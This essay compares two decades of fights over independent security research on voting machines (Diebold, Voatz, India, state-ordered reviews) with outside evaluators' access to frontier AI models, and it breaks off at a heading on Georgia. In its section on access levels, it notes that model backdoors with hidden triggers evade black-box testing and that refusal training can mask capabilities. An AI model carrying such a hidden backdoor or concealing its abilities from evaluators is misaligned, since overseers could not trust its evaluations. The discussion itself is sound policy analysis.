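# What fights over independent access to voting technology teach about external access to frontier models

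## What does it mean for outsiders to have access to a voting system or an AI model?

External access is the ability of people outside a company to examine a product whose workings the company keeps private. Election officials, voting-machine companies and computer scientists have argued for more than twenty years about who may look inside the machines that count votes, on what conditions, and who may publish the results. The companies that build the most capable AI models are now negotiating much the same conditions with the outside bodies that test them. People may be able to learn from the voting-machine arrangements, which have run long enough to show how they turned out. But voting machines and AI models are very different, so each lesson needs checking against those differences.

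### Voting systems and the people who certify them

*Federal Standards and Guidelines for Voting Systems* (Shanton 2023), a report for the US Congress, gives the legal definition of a voting system: all the equipment, software and documentation used to define ballots, cast and count votes, report results and keep an audit trail, plus the practices for testing the system and recording its faults. A system is proprietary when a company owns it and keeps secret its source code, the human-readable instructions from which a program is built.

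Only a few companies make and sell voting systems. The nonprofit Verified Voting's *Price of Voting* (2021) put the combined US market share of Election Systems & Software, Dominion and Hart InterCivic at 88.8%. Five years later, Nissenbaum's *Do Chinese-made parts pose a threat to U.S. voting machines?* (2026) reported that three companies served around 85% of registered voters. Dominion now belongs to Liberty Vote, a company owned by a former Republican election official, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). The big vendors guard their technology closely. Levine's *Can publicly viewable software code help restore faith in voting machines?* (2025) described an exception, the nonprofit VotingWorks, which puts its code online for anyone to read.

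States and localities choose voting systems and sign the contracts. The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC), which Congress created in 2002, runs a federal certification programme. The programme is voluntary under federal law, but many states have written it into their own laws. According to a 2020 count that Shanton cites, 37 states and the District of Columbia used some or all of it. The EAC accredits laboratories, which test vendors' systems against federal guidelines. To get a certificate, a vendor mainly needs a laboratory to confirm that its system meets those guidelines.

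Laboratories test voting systems to protect the public, but the vendors pay them, mostly because nobody else would. The Federal Election Commission adopted the first national standards for computer-based voting in January 1990, but no national organisation then existed to test systems against them, according to the Election Assistance Commission's first certification manual. In 1992 the National Association of State Election Directors, a body of state officials, volunteered to accredit laboratories. Its voting systems chairman, Thomas Wilkey, later said that the federal government would not take the lead in choosing the testers or pay them, and that the association needed more than a year to find one interested company. Poovey (2004) recorded his account in *Secretive testing firms certify nation's vote count machines*, along with the result: the three approved firms said their contracts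 with vendors committed them to secrecy, and a spokesman for one said, "Our work on election machines is off-limits."

*Independent Testing of Voting Systems* (Coggins, 2004) describes the same arrangement from the inside, as Coggins was a director at one of the three laboratories. A vendor signed a separate contract with each laboratory, paid a total of $150,000 to $400,000 to have one system tested, and waited between two months and a year. The finished report went to the vendor and to a technical committee of the state directors' association. More than 40 states required this testing before they would consider a machine. A laboratory's task was only to check the machine against the federal standards of the time, known as the VSS, and Coggins wrote that "an ugly voting system that meets VSS requirements merits recommendation." Risks that broke no standard went into the report's conclusion,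 which officials might see but voters would not.

*Testimony of Lawrence Norden*, given for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argued that letting vendors choose and directly pay their testers looked like a conflict of interest and created perverse incentives. The EAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* replied that many other government and private testing programmes work this way. The testers' competence was also a problem. Ciber, the largest tester of voting software, had failed since the previous summer to meet federal quality standards, according to VotersUnite's *Testing the Testers* (2007). Joseph Hall, a researcher who had criticised the old regime, came to a more moderate view. He wrote that serious vulnerabilities had slipped through, but he was not convinced that different people or a different process would have been enough, since the technology and testing methods also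 needed fixing. That seems right, because even a laboratory with no conflicts of interest would have passed an insecure machine if the standards left out the weakness.

US vendors still pay the laboratories that test their machines, but the rules are tighter and much of the earlier secrecy is gone. The EAC's *VSTL Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026) requires laboratories to refuse any payment that depends on the outcome and bars vendors from changing laboratories partway through. The commission publishes the test reports, except for legally protected information such as trade secrets. It has also abolished waivers for conflicts of interest, according to the change list in the EAC's *Approving VSTL Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026), but the manual still does not count a contract to test a vendor's machine as a conflict. Since late 2022, certification has also included an intrusion test, which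 is an authorised attempt to break into the system, and the EAC (2026) told election officials that Congress has now made this a legal requirement.

### What there is to examine in a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at performance no more than a year behind the best. Developers are the companies that train these models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

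A developer produces a model's behaviour by running a huge body of data through a training process, rather than by writing it line by line. The process adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model produces useful text. An outsider therefore learns fairly little about that behaviour from reading the surrounding program code.

Every user sees the model's outputs. The weights are the model itself, and anyone who copies them can run it. Developers also save checkpoints, versions of the model from different points in training, which let an examiner see how its behaviour changed. An examiner can look in the training data for hints about what the model may have learned, for instance whether they included material on dangerous pathogens. Developers add safeguards by training the model to refuse certain requests and by using separate filters to screen prompts and answers. An examiner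 who tests only the finished product may mistake a refusal for an inability, so evaluators ask for a version without the refusal training.

The last item is the company's own records, including internal test results, incident logs and documents on how managers decided to release a model. Brundage and colleagues would add staff interviews and figures on how the company allocates its computing power, because a model can do harm while only the company's employees are using it, and no test of a public product would reveal that.

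### Four kinds of access

Black-box access means being able only to send inputs to a system and see its outputs. In a logic and accuracy test, election officials feed in a known pattern of votes before polling day and check that the totals match. An AI evaluator might put hard questions about virology to an unreleased model and grade the answers. Both kinds of test can miss behaviour that appears only under particular conditions. Malicious code that runs only while the polls are open will pass a test held the day before, so some officials, Shanton explains, also test randomly chosen machines during the election. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors in models, meaning hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off.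 There are too many possible inputs for sampling to find the trigger reliably.

With grey-box access, the examiner also sees some of the internals. A voting examiner might be allowed to run the machine and read its error logs but not its source code. In AI, grey-box access commonly includes log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next piece of text. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in a thousand tries. An examiner who samples a hundred answers will miss it about nine times in ten, but can find it from the log-probabilities without any sampling. Charnock and colleagues also class the ability to train the model further on the examiner's own data as grey-box access. Such training can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss.

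White-box access lets evaluators inspect a system's internals. The laboratories that Coggins described had this access. They checked the source code for hard-coded passwords and for openings that would let someone replace the program, then watched the vendor build the software from that code to ensure that they were testing the program they had reviewed. With white-box access to a model, evaluators can read and alter the numbers that pass through it as it runs, and retrain it towards goals they choose. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which such methods found dangerous capabilities that questioning the model had missed. Evaluators do not need to take away a copy of the model, because they can work on the developer's premises or through a controlled connection.

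Outside-the-box access is access to the documents and people around the system. Voting laboratories used it when they read a vendor's technical documentation and assessed its earlier tests before planning their own. Charnock and colleagues call the AI equivalent "model information", and the amount evaluators receive varies widely. The evaluation nonprofit METR received limited information when OpenAI assured it that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results. With full access, an evaluator could read the internal reports and transcripts and judge for itself whether they contradicted its findings.

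### The terms on which outsiders get in

An evaluator examines a system under an agreement with its maker or a public authority, while an independent researcher studies it without any agreement with the maker. Most terms about access describe what these two groups are allowed to do and what may happen to them afterwards.

Under structured access, the maker keeps control of the system and grants access to chosen people for chosen uses. For example, a developer can let evaluators run analyses on a model through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that limits what a person may reveal about what they saw. Depending on how it is drafted, it can cover a trade secret, a dangerous detail or an embarrassing finding.

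A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith research from lawsuits, prosecution or loss of access if the researcher keeps to stated rules. Coordinated disclosure means telling the maker about a flaw first and publishing after a period for repair. Policies often combine the two. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Program* of Enhanced Voting, an election-technology vendor, offers authorisation to researchers who make a good-faith effort to follow it and asks them to wait before going public. A third party can also coordinate disclosure. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA takes in reports, checks them and works through the problem with the vendor. According to TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox*, five cybersecurity bodies warned in July 2026 guidance that reports sent through ordinary customer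 support may go unread or leak by accident.

### What each party wants

Makers want to protect what they spent money to create. A rival could copy a vendor's code or a developer's training methods, and Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Makers also worry about security, since a file of working attacks on a model's safeguards would help criminals if it leaked. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, therefore recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting weights and training data. Even Brundage and colleagues, who want far deeper audits than developers now allow, accept that many details should stay confidential. But a published flaw also hurts a maker's sales and reputation, and outsiders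 cannot easily tell which of these concerns lies behind a refusal.

The customer or public authority wants a working system, delivered on time, and some proof that it works to show to others. Election officials are not neutral, because once they have bought a machine, its flaws are their problem too. VotersUnite complained that officials answered criticism by pointing to the certificate. For AI models, the corresponding bodies are regulators and government testing institutes.

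Examiners want access that is deep and long enough to reach a sound conclusion, and the freedom to publish it. Examiners paid by the maker also want to be hired again. The public mostly cannot examine anything and wants a better reason for trust than the maker's word. Stanford computer scientist David Dill told Poovey that electronic voting was almost as bad as letting a private firm count the ballots in secret and then burn the results.

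### Five questions for any arrangement

Access arrangements with similar names can differ a great deal in practice. Five questions bring the differences out.

1. Who chooses the examiners? In 2004 the vendor hired from a list of three accredited firms. A developer that invites an evaluator in under a private contract makes its own choice, and independent researchers choose themselves.
2. How deep may they look, and for how long? The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most, Charnock and colleagues report.
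3. Who controls publication? Vendors' contracts once kept laboratory findings from the public, and the EAC now publishes the reports itself. Brundage and colleagues find that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on private information.
4. What protects them? A laboratory has its contract. An independent researcher may have a safe harbour, or nothing.
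5. Who must act on what they find? The state directors' committee could withhold the qualification number that most states required, and the EAC can withdraw a certificate. The Frontier Model Forum describes outside assessments as something that informs a developer's decisions, which leaves the developer free to disagree and release the model anyway.

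## What happened to people who studied voting machines without permission?

Vendors did not lend their machines to independent researchers, so those without an agreement had to get access another way. In the best-known cases, researchers studied leaked source code, a machine from a private owner, another from an anonymous source, and a phone app that anybody could download. They found serious flaws in every case. Companies and governments responded with press statements, copyright complaints, a report to the FBI and, in India, an arrest.

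### The leaked Diebold code, 2003

Diebold was the second-largest US vendor of electronic voting machines when its source code appeared on the open internet. The writer Bev Harris announced the find. The Johns Hopkins computer scientist Avi Rubin recalls, in a memoir extract on the bookseller Powell's website, that David Dill phoned him in July 2003 to ask whether he knew the code could be downloaded.

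Rubin and three co-authors released their analysis on 23 July. *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System* (Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues, 2004) covered only the unencrypted files for the AccuVote-TS, a touchscreen machine that kept no paper record of each vote. These files contained about 50,000 lines of code, the latest from April 2002. The researchers did not have the code for the central server that collects the results.

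A voter using this machine inserted a smartcard, voted, and returned the card after the machine had cancelled it. The machine had no cryptographic way to tell a genuine card from a forgery, so a voter could program cards at home and use them to vote multiple times. A forged card could also let a voter see partial results or end the election early. When the machines sent results to the server, neither authenticated the other or checked whether the data had been altered in transit. Kohno and colleagues added that an attacker could have discovered even the worst of the outsider attacks without the source code, so keeping the code secret had not protected the machines from them.

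Diebold published a rebuttal two days later. Maryland and Ohio then commissioned their own reviews from the firms SAIC, RABA and Compuware. These reviews supported the findings and showed that many of the flaws remained in newer versions, including the machines Maryland had just bought. But the machines stayed in use. *Report Claims Very Serious Diebold Voting Machine Flaws* (2006), a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, lists 37 states that used Diebold touchscreens in the November 2004 general election.

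### Diebold's emails and the takedown notices

Early in 2003, unknown people copied an archive of Diebold's internal emails and put it online. In some, employees acknowledged problems with the machines. Two Swarthmore College students, Nelson Pavlosky and Luke Smith, posted copies, and the news site IndyMedia linked to the archive.

Diebold sent dozens of copyright complaints to the companies and colleges that provided their internet access. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a provider that hosts someone else's material is safe from a copyright suit if it promptly removes the material once the owner complains, so providers have good reason to comply without asking whether the complaint is sound. Swarthmore made the students take the emails down. IndyMedia's provider, a nonprofit called the Online Policy Group, refused to act, even though its own supplier had warned that it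 might cut off the group's service.

The students and the nonprofit sued, and Diebold promised to send no more notices about the emails. The federal judge decided the rest of the case in *Online Policy Group v. Diebold, Inc.* (Fogel, 2004), holding that no reasonable copyright owner could have believed that copyright protected the emails about technical problems. Diebold had claimed that some of the archive had no public-interest value, but it never identified which emails it meant. It also never sued anyone for posting the emails, which suggested to Fogel that it had used the safe harbour provisions "as a sword to suppress publication of embarrassing content."

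Diebold paid $125,000 in damages and legal fees. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represented the plaintiffs, announced the settlement in *False Accusation of Infringement Results in Hefty Payment of Legal Fees, Damages*. According to EFF, Diebold was the first company a court had held liable for knowingly making false claims in takedown notices. The sum was probably small for a company of Diebold's size, but the ruling showed that companies could have to pay for making such claims. The ruling did not decide whether researchers could lawfully bypass the digital locks on a voting machine, a question that falls under a different part of the DMCA, Section 1201.

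### The Princeton machine, 2006

A private party gave a team at Princeton an AccuVote-TS. Feldman, Halderman and Felten could therefore test attacks on the machine itself that earlier researchers had only been able to infer from its code, and they reported the results in *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuVote-TS Voting Machine*. They wrote a program that moved votes from one candidate to another and altered the logs and counters to match. Anyone left alone with the machine for a minute could install it. The memory card sat behind a locked door, but one member of the team could pick the lock in under ten seconds, and the key was a standard type also used for office furniture and hotel minibars.

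The team also built a virus. An infected machine copied the virus to any memory card inserted into it, and the card infected the next machine that started up with it inside. Election workers routinely moved cards between machines to load ballots and collect results, so the virus could spread without a network.

Diebold said publicly that the software was "two generations old" and that the team had ignored normal security procedures. The researchers answered line by line in Princeton CITP's *Refuting Diebold's Response*. They had withheld some details an attacker would need, and Princeton CITP (2006) said the attacks had probably never been used in a real election. That November, according to Feldman and colleagues, 385 US counties, together home to more than a tenth of the country's registered voters, used the AccuVote-TS or its newer relative.

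### The arrest of Hari Prasad, 2010

Two government-owned companies developed India's voting machines. Hari Prasad, who ran a technology firm in Hyderabad, had repeatedly offered to examine the machines with the Election Commission, which never allowed a complete independent review. In February 2010 an anonymous source brought him one. He studied it with Alex Halderman, by then at the University of Michigan, and the Dutch technologist Rop Gonggrijp. EFF explains that they could not extract the software from its processor because they had promised to return the machine intact.

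The resulting paper, Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues' *Security Analysis of India's Electronic Voting Machines*, included two working attacks, one through the display that shows the results and one that changed the votes in memory. In Princeton CITP's *Indian E-Voting Researcher Remains in Police Custody*, Halderman wrote that the machines shared most of the weaknesses of paper ballots and added a new one, because somebody could tamper with a machine months or years before an election. He also wrote that the study gave nobody grounds to claim that a past election had been stolen.

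About ten police officers came to Prasad's home at 5:30 in the morning on 21 August 2010. According to Halderman's account in Princeton CITP's *Electronic Voting Researcher Arrested Over Anonymous Source*, they told Prasad that they were under pressure from the top and would leave him alone if he named the source. He refused, and they drove him 14 hours to Mumbai. Police accused him of stealing the machine from a government office there, and prosecutors charged him with housebreaking and theft. Prasad's co-authors believed that the source had lawful access to the machine.

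Prasad got bail after seven days. The News Minute's *EVM 'expert' or 'thief'?* reported that the court saw no "dishonest intention" in what he had done. In December, officials at Delhi airport held Halderman for about 16 hours and Gonggrijp for about 12, then let them in on condition that they stayed away from the conference where they and Prasad were due to speak. According to EFF (2010), prosecutors had a bail hearing moved to the day of the talk, so Prasad could not give it either. The judge at that hearing criticised the police for seeking custody of Prasad without finding out who had taken the machine.

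In 2019 the Election Commission was still refusing to deal with Prasad because of the case, although he told ThePrint that police had never filed a formal charge sheet (*The ‘EVM thief’ at heart of TDP-EC tiff*). By then he was advising a party leader who was disputing an election, which gave the commission another reason to distrust him. Meanwhile, India had changed its rules in 2013 to allow paper slips that let voters check their choices, and it used them in every constituency in 2019, according to CEO Delhi (2024), the capital's election office. Political parties and the Supreme Court also played a part in that change, so nobody can say how much the study contributed.

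### Voatz, 2018 to 2020

In the 2018 midterm elections, West Virginia let some voters abroad vote with a phone app made by Voatz, a Boston company. Voatz said a blockchain, a shared record designed to be hard to alter, protected their votes. It declined to publish a technical description, citing its intellectual property.

The first outsider known to have got into trouble over Voatz's voting app was a University of Michigan student who, in 2018, analysed the app while it was running. Voatz reported the incident to the authorities, and the FBI investigated. The student was doing the research for an undergraduate course on election security, according to a court brief quoted by CoinDesk (2020). No prosecution became public.

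Three researchers at MIT, Specter, Koppel and Weitzner, knew about this when they began their own study. They did not test a running election server, which *The Ballot is Busted Before the Blockchain* says would raise "unacceptable legal and ethical concerns". Instead, they downloaded Voatz's Android app from Google's public store on 1 January 2020, worked out from its code what the company's server must do, and wrote a substitute of about 1,200 lines. They then redirected the app to their own machine so that nothing they did would reach Voatz. The work was slow, and they could only guess at what happened on Voatz's side. When guessing, they assumed in Voatz's favour that the blockchain was secure and recorded everything the app sent.

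The app had serious security flaws. It sent each vote to an ordinary company server before the vote could reach any blockchain, so whoever controlled that server could read or change it. Someone who had taken over a voter's phone could switch off the malware scanner with four lines of code and submit a different vote while the screen showed the voter's real choice. The app protected the voter's stored login details and voting history with an eight-digit PIN, which a laptop could guess in about two days. Someone who only watched the encrypted traffic might also be able to work out how a person had voted.

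Voatz accused the MIT team of faulty analysis and "untested claims", MIT Technology Review reported. It also complained that the app version was out of date and that the researchers had never connected to its real servers. But Voatz and one of its funders had already hired a security firm, Trail of Bits, to examine the system with access to the source code. Trail of Bits published its report in March 2020, confirming the MIT findings and adding dozens more. West Virginia had by then switched to another supplier for its primary. Later that month HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws, dropped Voatz as a client because of how it had treated researchers.

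### Does research need the company's permission?

Voatz next took its argument to the US Supreme Court, in a case about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). This 1986 federal law makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the authorisation one has. Nathan Van Buren, a police officer, had taken a bribe to look someone up in a police database that he was entitled to use. Prosecutors said he had exceeded his authorised access by using the database for a forbidden purpose. Researchers cared about the case because companies often ban security analysis in their terms of use, as SecurityWeek explained. If breaking such a rule exceeded a person's authorisation, a researcher who ignored the terms could be committing a federal crime.

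EFF and a group of security researchers filed a brief that cited the Voatz referral and asked the court to read the law narrowly. Voatz filed its own brief in September 2020, arguing that researchers needed "no narrowing" of the law (quoted in CyberScoop's *Security researchers slam Voatz brief to the Supreme Court on anti-hacking law*) and that they should tell a company and get its approval before looking for flaws. In its *Statement on Amicus Brief*, Voatz said the other side wanted researchers to have an "unfettered ability to attack live systems" without identifying themselves.

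Voatz had a point about live systems. During an election, a company that sees someone probing its servers cannot know whether it is dealing with a student or a foreign intelligence service, so it is reasonable for the company to report the probe. But Voatz's rule would also have required the MIT team to get the company's permission, even though the team had never touched a live system. Security researchers argued more broadly in their *Response to Voatz's Supreme Court Amicus Brief* (2020) that a broad reading of the law would increase the fear that already kept people from doing useful work.

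In June 2021 the court sided with Van Buren by six votes to three. It held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter files or other parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. The justices did not decide whether a written rule is enough to put something off limits or whether a technical barrier is needed. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. That removed much of the criminal risk, but a later administration can withdraw the policy, and companies can still sue.

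### Were the vendors right about laboratory attacks?

The vendors' best argument was that a voting machine is only one part of an election. Diebold made it at length in its *Technical Response To The Johns Hopkins Study* (2003). The company said the researchers had run an old version of the software on an ordinary computer with a keyboard and an internet connection, neither of which a real voting terminal had. It added that officials would notice if the unofficial results sent by modem differed from those on the memory cards, that seals would show tampering, and that a rogue programmer would have to get past quality control, outside testers, observers and poll workers.

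That is a reasonable way to think about security, because a flaw in a machine doesn't by itself show how likely a stolen election is. SAIC accepted part of this view. In its review for Maryland, it concluded that the state's election procedures reduced many of the risks the Johns Hopkins paper had described, though it still found serious problems.

Diebold's defences did badly when people tested them. Kohno and colleagues report that RABA's team tried some of the attacks in a mock election, voting more than once with altered smartcards and reordering the ballot so that people voted for the wrong candidates. The Princeton virus travelled on the same memory cards that Diebold relied on to catch false results. Diebold insisted in 2006 that the machines were never on a network, but its manual explained how to send results over one, according to Princeton CITP's *Networking Diebold Voting Machines*.

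The complaint that researchers had tested old versions was stronger in principle. Feldman and colleagues conceded that Diebold might have fixed some of the problems since the 2002 software they tested. Other problems came from the machine's basic design, and no update could easily remove them. California's expert advisers had also reviewed more recent code earlier in 2006. Their report, *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuBasic Interpreter* (Wagner, Jefferson and Bishop, 2006), confirmed that an attack an outsider had demonstrated on Diebold's ballot scanners was real, and noted that the official testing laboratories had never thoroughly reviewed the scripts involved. The complaint is also weaker when it comes from a vendor that will not let outsiders test its current version.

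No reviewer with full access has yet publicly confirmed or refuted the 2010 attacks on the Indian machines. Newslaundry's *‘Don’t delete EVM data’* (2025) reported that a lawyer for petitioners was still asking the Supreme Court in February 2025 to let someone examine the hardware and software.

### What did the threats achieve?

All four studies were published despite the threats, and the Diebold emails stayed online. The lawsuit over the emails probably drew more attention to them than two students could have attracted alone.

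The threats worked better on the people around the researchers. Swarthmore had little to gain from a court fight and gave in. The Indian police wanted whoever had supplied the machine more than they wanted Prasad, and anyone else thinking of lending one to a researcher could see the risk. In 2008 New Jersey officials dropped a plan to hand over a machine for study because another vendor, Sequoia, threatened legal action. Independent research depended on such people. The Princeton team wrote that it had studied Diebold's machine because that was the one it could get, and that it did not know whether other vendors' machines were any safer.

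Fear of the law also changed how researchers worked. The MIT team spent its time rebuilding a server and learned less than it could have from the real one. In India, Prasad and his co-authors lost the chance to give a conference talk. Prasad also spent a week in custody and lost much of his standing with the commission.

Studies that nobody began are much harder to count. A researcher who reads about an FBI investigation and picks another topic leaves no record, and may not be able to say how much the investigation mattered. The cases that became public also tend to involve people backed by a university or a legal charity, who were best able to resist. Stanford CIS (2020), the law school's Center for Internet and Society, argued that the Voatz referral served as a warning to the whole security community. Prasad worried that his arrest would have the same effect in India. Both claims are plausible,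 but neither is a measurement, and both come from people on one side of the dispute.

The Voatz app comes closest to a test of whether fear deters researchers, because the effects of fear and lack of access are easier to separate there. Anyone could download the app, and the company had no simple way to stop them, whereas an AI developer can close a researcher's account. Yet Specter and colleagues found no published in-depth security analysis before their own, more than a year after the app was first used in a federal election. The one earlier attempt they mention ended with a student being referred to the FBI. Other things could explain the lack of published analyses, since Voatz had scrambled much of the app's code to make it hard to read and only about 600 people had voted with it. But if the referral did deter other researchers, the absence of published work is about the only evidence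 we would expect to find.

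## What did permitted reviews of voting machines find, and what did confidentiality cost?

Even when a county has bought its voting machines, its contract with the vendor may forbid lending one to a researcher. Researchers who got permission usually got it from a state official or a judge who could overrule the vendor. They saw much more than people working from leaked code or a borrowed machine, but some had to wait years to tell the public what they had found.

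### Contracts that stopped officials from allowing tests

In 2007 Hall studied 55 contracts between voting-machine vendors and state or local election offices. He used the contracts he could get, many from California, Ohio and Florida, and warned that they were not a representative sample. Even these were hard to get. A California state board refused to give him parts of Solano County's contract with Diebold because the company had labelled them trade secrets, and two contracts with Election Systems & Software (ES&S) made their own terms confidential.

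The contracts commonly banned copying and reverse engineering, and some restricted analysis of the system in general. Often only the customer's employees, agents or contractors could work with the machines. Some contracts were so restrictive that their drafters added a clause allowing voters to use the machines. Diebold also barred customers from running its software outside their own jurisdiction, which would stop a county from sending a machine to a university laboratory in another state.

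The penalties for breaching confidentiality gave officials another reason to be careful. One contract capped each side's liability at the value of the deal, but the cap did not cover breaches of confidentiality. An official who was unsure whether a test broke the contract could therefore risk an unlimited claim for damages. Hall thought such terms would lead counties to withhold even information they were free to release.

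Buyers could get better terms if they negotiated them before signing. Utah's 2006 contract required Diebold to cooperate with an independent security review of its source code, and Michigan and Ohio had also secured rights to test the software. States had more bargaining power than counties, and Hall knew of only one local government with anything similar, Alameda County in California. Its contract allowed an outside review only if votes were lost or changed without explanation during an election and a court or the state's top election official called for a review. The reviewer also had to be acceptable to the vendor and sign a confidentiality agreement.

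After New Jersey's presidential primary on 5 February 2008, at least 37 Sequoia AVC Advantage voting machines in at least eight counties reported more votes in a party's primary than voters who had taken part in it. Sequoia blamed poll workers for pressing buttons in an unusual order, and state officials said that the vote counts themselves were unaffected. Union County wanted an outside opinion and asked two Princeton computer scientists, Ed Felten and Andrew Appel, to examine the machines.

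Sequoia threatened the county with legal action in a letter, and the county dropped the plan, according to eWeek's *N.J. Bows to Sequoia Pressure*. A Sequoia vice-president also emailed the two professors on 14 March, and Felten published the message in Princeton CITP's *Interesting Email from Sequoia*. The vice-president wrote that lending them a machine would violate the county's licence and that the company had hired lawyers to stop "any non-compliant analysis". He added that Sequoia would act against any publication of its software, the software's behaviour or reports about it. The professors had signed nothing with Sequoia, so the company might have struggled to enforce the licence against them. But the county had signed, and the professors needed it to lend them a machine.

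### California and Ohio: reviews ordered by the state

State election chiefs had more leverage than counties because they could withdraw a machine's approval. In 2007 California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, used that power to order a review of the systems certified in her state. She hired the University of California, which assembled separate teams to read each vendor's source code, study its documents and attack its machines. The California Secretary of State's *Top-to-Bottom Review* lists Halderman and Feldman among the code reviewers. They had studied the Diebold machine at Princeton a year earlier without the company's permission. The reviewers still worried about lawsuits. A commenter under the Sequoia email, who claimed to have been one of them, said that the university had employed them all so that the state could protect them if a vendor sued.

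*Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System* (Blaze, Cordero and colleagues, 2007) describes how the reviewers protected Sequoia's code. They kept it on drives in a safe, inside an alarmed room on the Berkeley campus that even the cleaners could not enter, and worked on computers with no internet connection. When they finished, they destroyed all the proprietary material and put file names, function names and line numbers in a separate confidential annex. Everything else could go into the public report.

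The team received the code on 7 June and delivered its report on 20 July. Sequoia's system had more than 800,000 lines of code, and the reviewers estimated that just reading it all would have taken them over a year. So they concentrated on the parts most likely to matter for security and moved on once they had good evidence of a weakness. They also lacked the tools to build the software, so they could not check that the code they had read was the code running in California's machines. They would probably have missed a deliberately hidden backdoor.

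Even so, the reviewers found serious weaknesses throughout the system. None of Sequoia's methods for sending results or updating software had reliable protection against tampering. The secret keys that protected the results were written permanently into the software and were apparently the same in every machine Sequoia sold. Anyone who got hold of one machine, in California or elsewhere, could extract the keys used in every California county that had bought the system.

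The teams that attacked the machines had just as little time. The Sequoia team, based at UCSB, worked for slightly more than four weeks, according to the university. All of these teams complained that they needed longer, the Princeton blog Freedom to Tinker noted, but they compromised all three systems they tested. Bishop (2007) explained in *Overview of Red Team Reports* that the teams had deliberately ignored any protection that election procedures might offer. That limits what their success proves about a real election, and Blaze and colleagues cautioned that the practical danger depended heavily on each county's locks, seals and staff. A year earlier, the Princeton team had left open whether other vendors' machines were any safer than Diebold's. The results settled that question by showing that Hart InterCivic's and Sequoia's machines had serious flaws too.

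Bowen released the first findings on 27 July, a week after the Sequoia code team had finished, and the code reports came out in early August. Blaze noted then that the documentation reviews were still missing "for some reason". On 3 August Bowen withdrew approval from all three reviewed systems and reapproved them with tighter conditions. ES&S provided access so late that the review went ahead without it, according to ABC News' *California Report Slams E-Voting System Security*. Bowen withdrew approval of the ES&S system on the same day as the others. Researchers then examined it, and the state approved it with conditions the following January.

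Ohio's secretary of state, Jennifer Brunner, ordered a similar study that did include ES&S, along with Hart and Premier, the new name for Diebold's voting business. Academic and commercial teams had the machines and their source code from September until 7 December 2007. Brunner published the results a week later in *Project EVEREST* (2007). Government Technology reported that the study found "critical security failures".

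The Brad Blog, an advocacy site, reported in *‘Critical Security Failures’ Leads Ohio Sec. of State to Recommend Ban* that Brunner called for Ohio to ban touchscreen machines and to scan ballots centrally instead of at polling places. Many Ohio counties still kept their touchscreens for years.

### New Jersey: a court order and two years of redactions

Outsiders got to examine New Jersey's voting machines because voters were already suing the state over them. The 2008 primary had undermined the state's claim that the machines were completely accurate, and the plaintiffs' lawyers used it to demand the machines and their source code. Appel, Ginsburg and colleagues recounted the dispute in *The New Jersey Voting-machine Lawsuit and the AVC Advantage DRE Voting Machine*. The judge, Linda Feinberg, first suggested that Appel make a short visit to the warehouse, but the plaintiffs wanted a team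 in a laboratory for months. Sequoia objected to any examination of its code and joined the case just to defend its intellectual property. The lawyers argued until 20 June, when the court issued a confidentiality order that "equally dissatisfied all the parties".

The order gave Appel and five colleagues 30 days in a room at State Police headquarters, where they worked unpaid. They could bring software in but take no data out. Despite the court's orders, they never received the full source code for the part of the machine that handled audio voting and had to work from the finished program instead.

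*Insecurities and Inaccuracies of the Sequoia AVC Advantage 9.00H DRE Voting Machine* (Appel, Ginsburg and colleagues, 2008) showed that a person could install vote-stealing software in seven minutes by swapping one chip. The machine could also lose votes without an attacker. If a poll worker had not activated it for the next voter, it still lit up that voter's choices and still displayed the message that the previous voter's vote had been recorded. The team also found at least two programming errors that the official testing laboratory had missed.

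The researchers had refused to start work unless they could discuss their findings in public, so the order let them publish 30 days after they delivered the report. They delivered it on 2 September. On 24 September, after Sequoia's lawyer complained about its contents, the judge told them not to release it. Appel protested in Freedom to Tinker's *Judge Suppresses Report on Voting Machine Security* (2008) that the judge had acted without any written motion. He also pointed out that state legislators had asked to read the report and could not, and that voters who wanted to avoid the machines had little time left to request a postal ballot.

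The judge allowed the release of a redacted version in mid-October, about two weeks after the date set in the original order and less than three weeks before the presidential election. She withheld only four paragraphs and some appendices while she considered whether they contained trade secrets. She let Appel publish the whole report on 5 October 2010, as he announced on the Princeton CITP blog.

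The report didn't get the machines removed. Feinberg upheld their use in 2010 but ordered a further review. A state committee then recommended recertifying them with extra security procedures. In 2013 the appeal judges agreed that the plaintiffs had not proved a violation of voting rights, but urged more study of whether the state could detect programming errors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Electronic voting machine use upheld in N.J* (2013). New Jersey's highest court declined to hear the case in February 2014, according to Election Law @ Moritz's *Gusciora v. Christie*. Bowen had been able to act on her reviewers' findings within days, but the New Jersey plaintiffs had to persuade a court that the flaws made the machines unlawful, which is much harder than showing that the flaws exist.

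### Georgia: a sealed report

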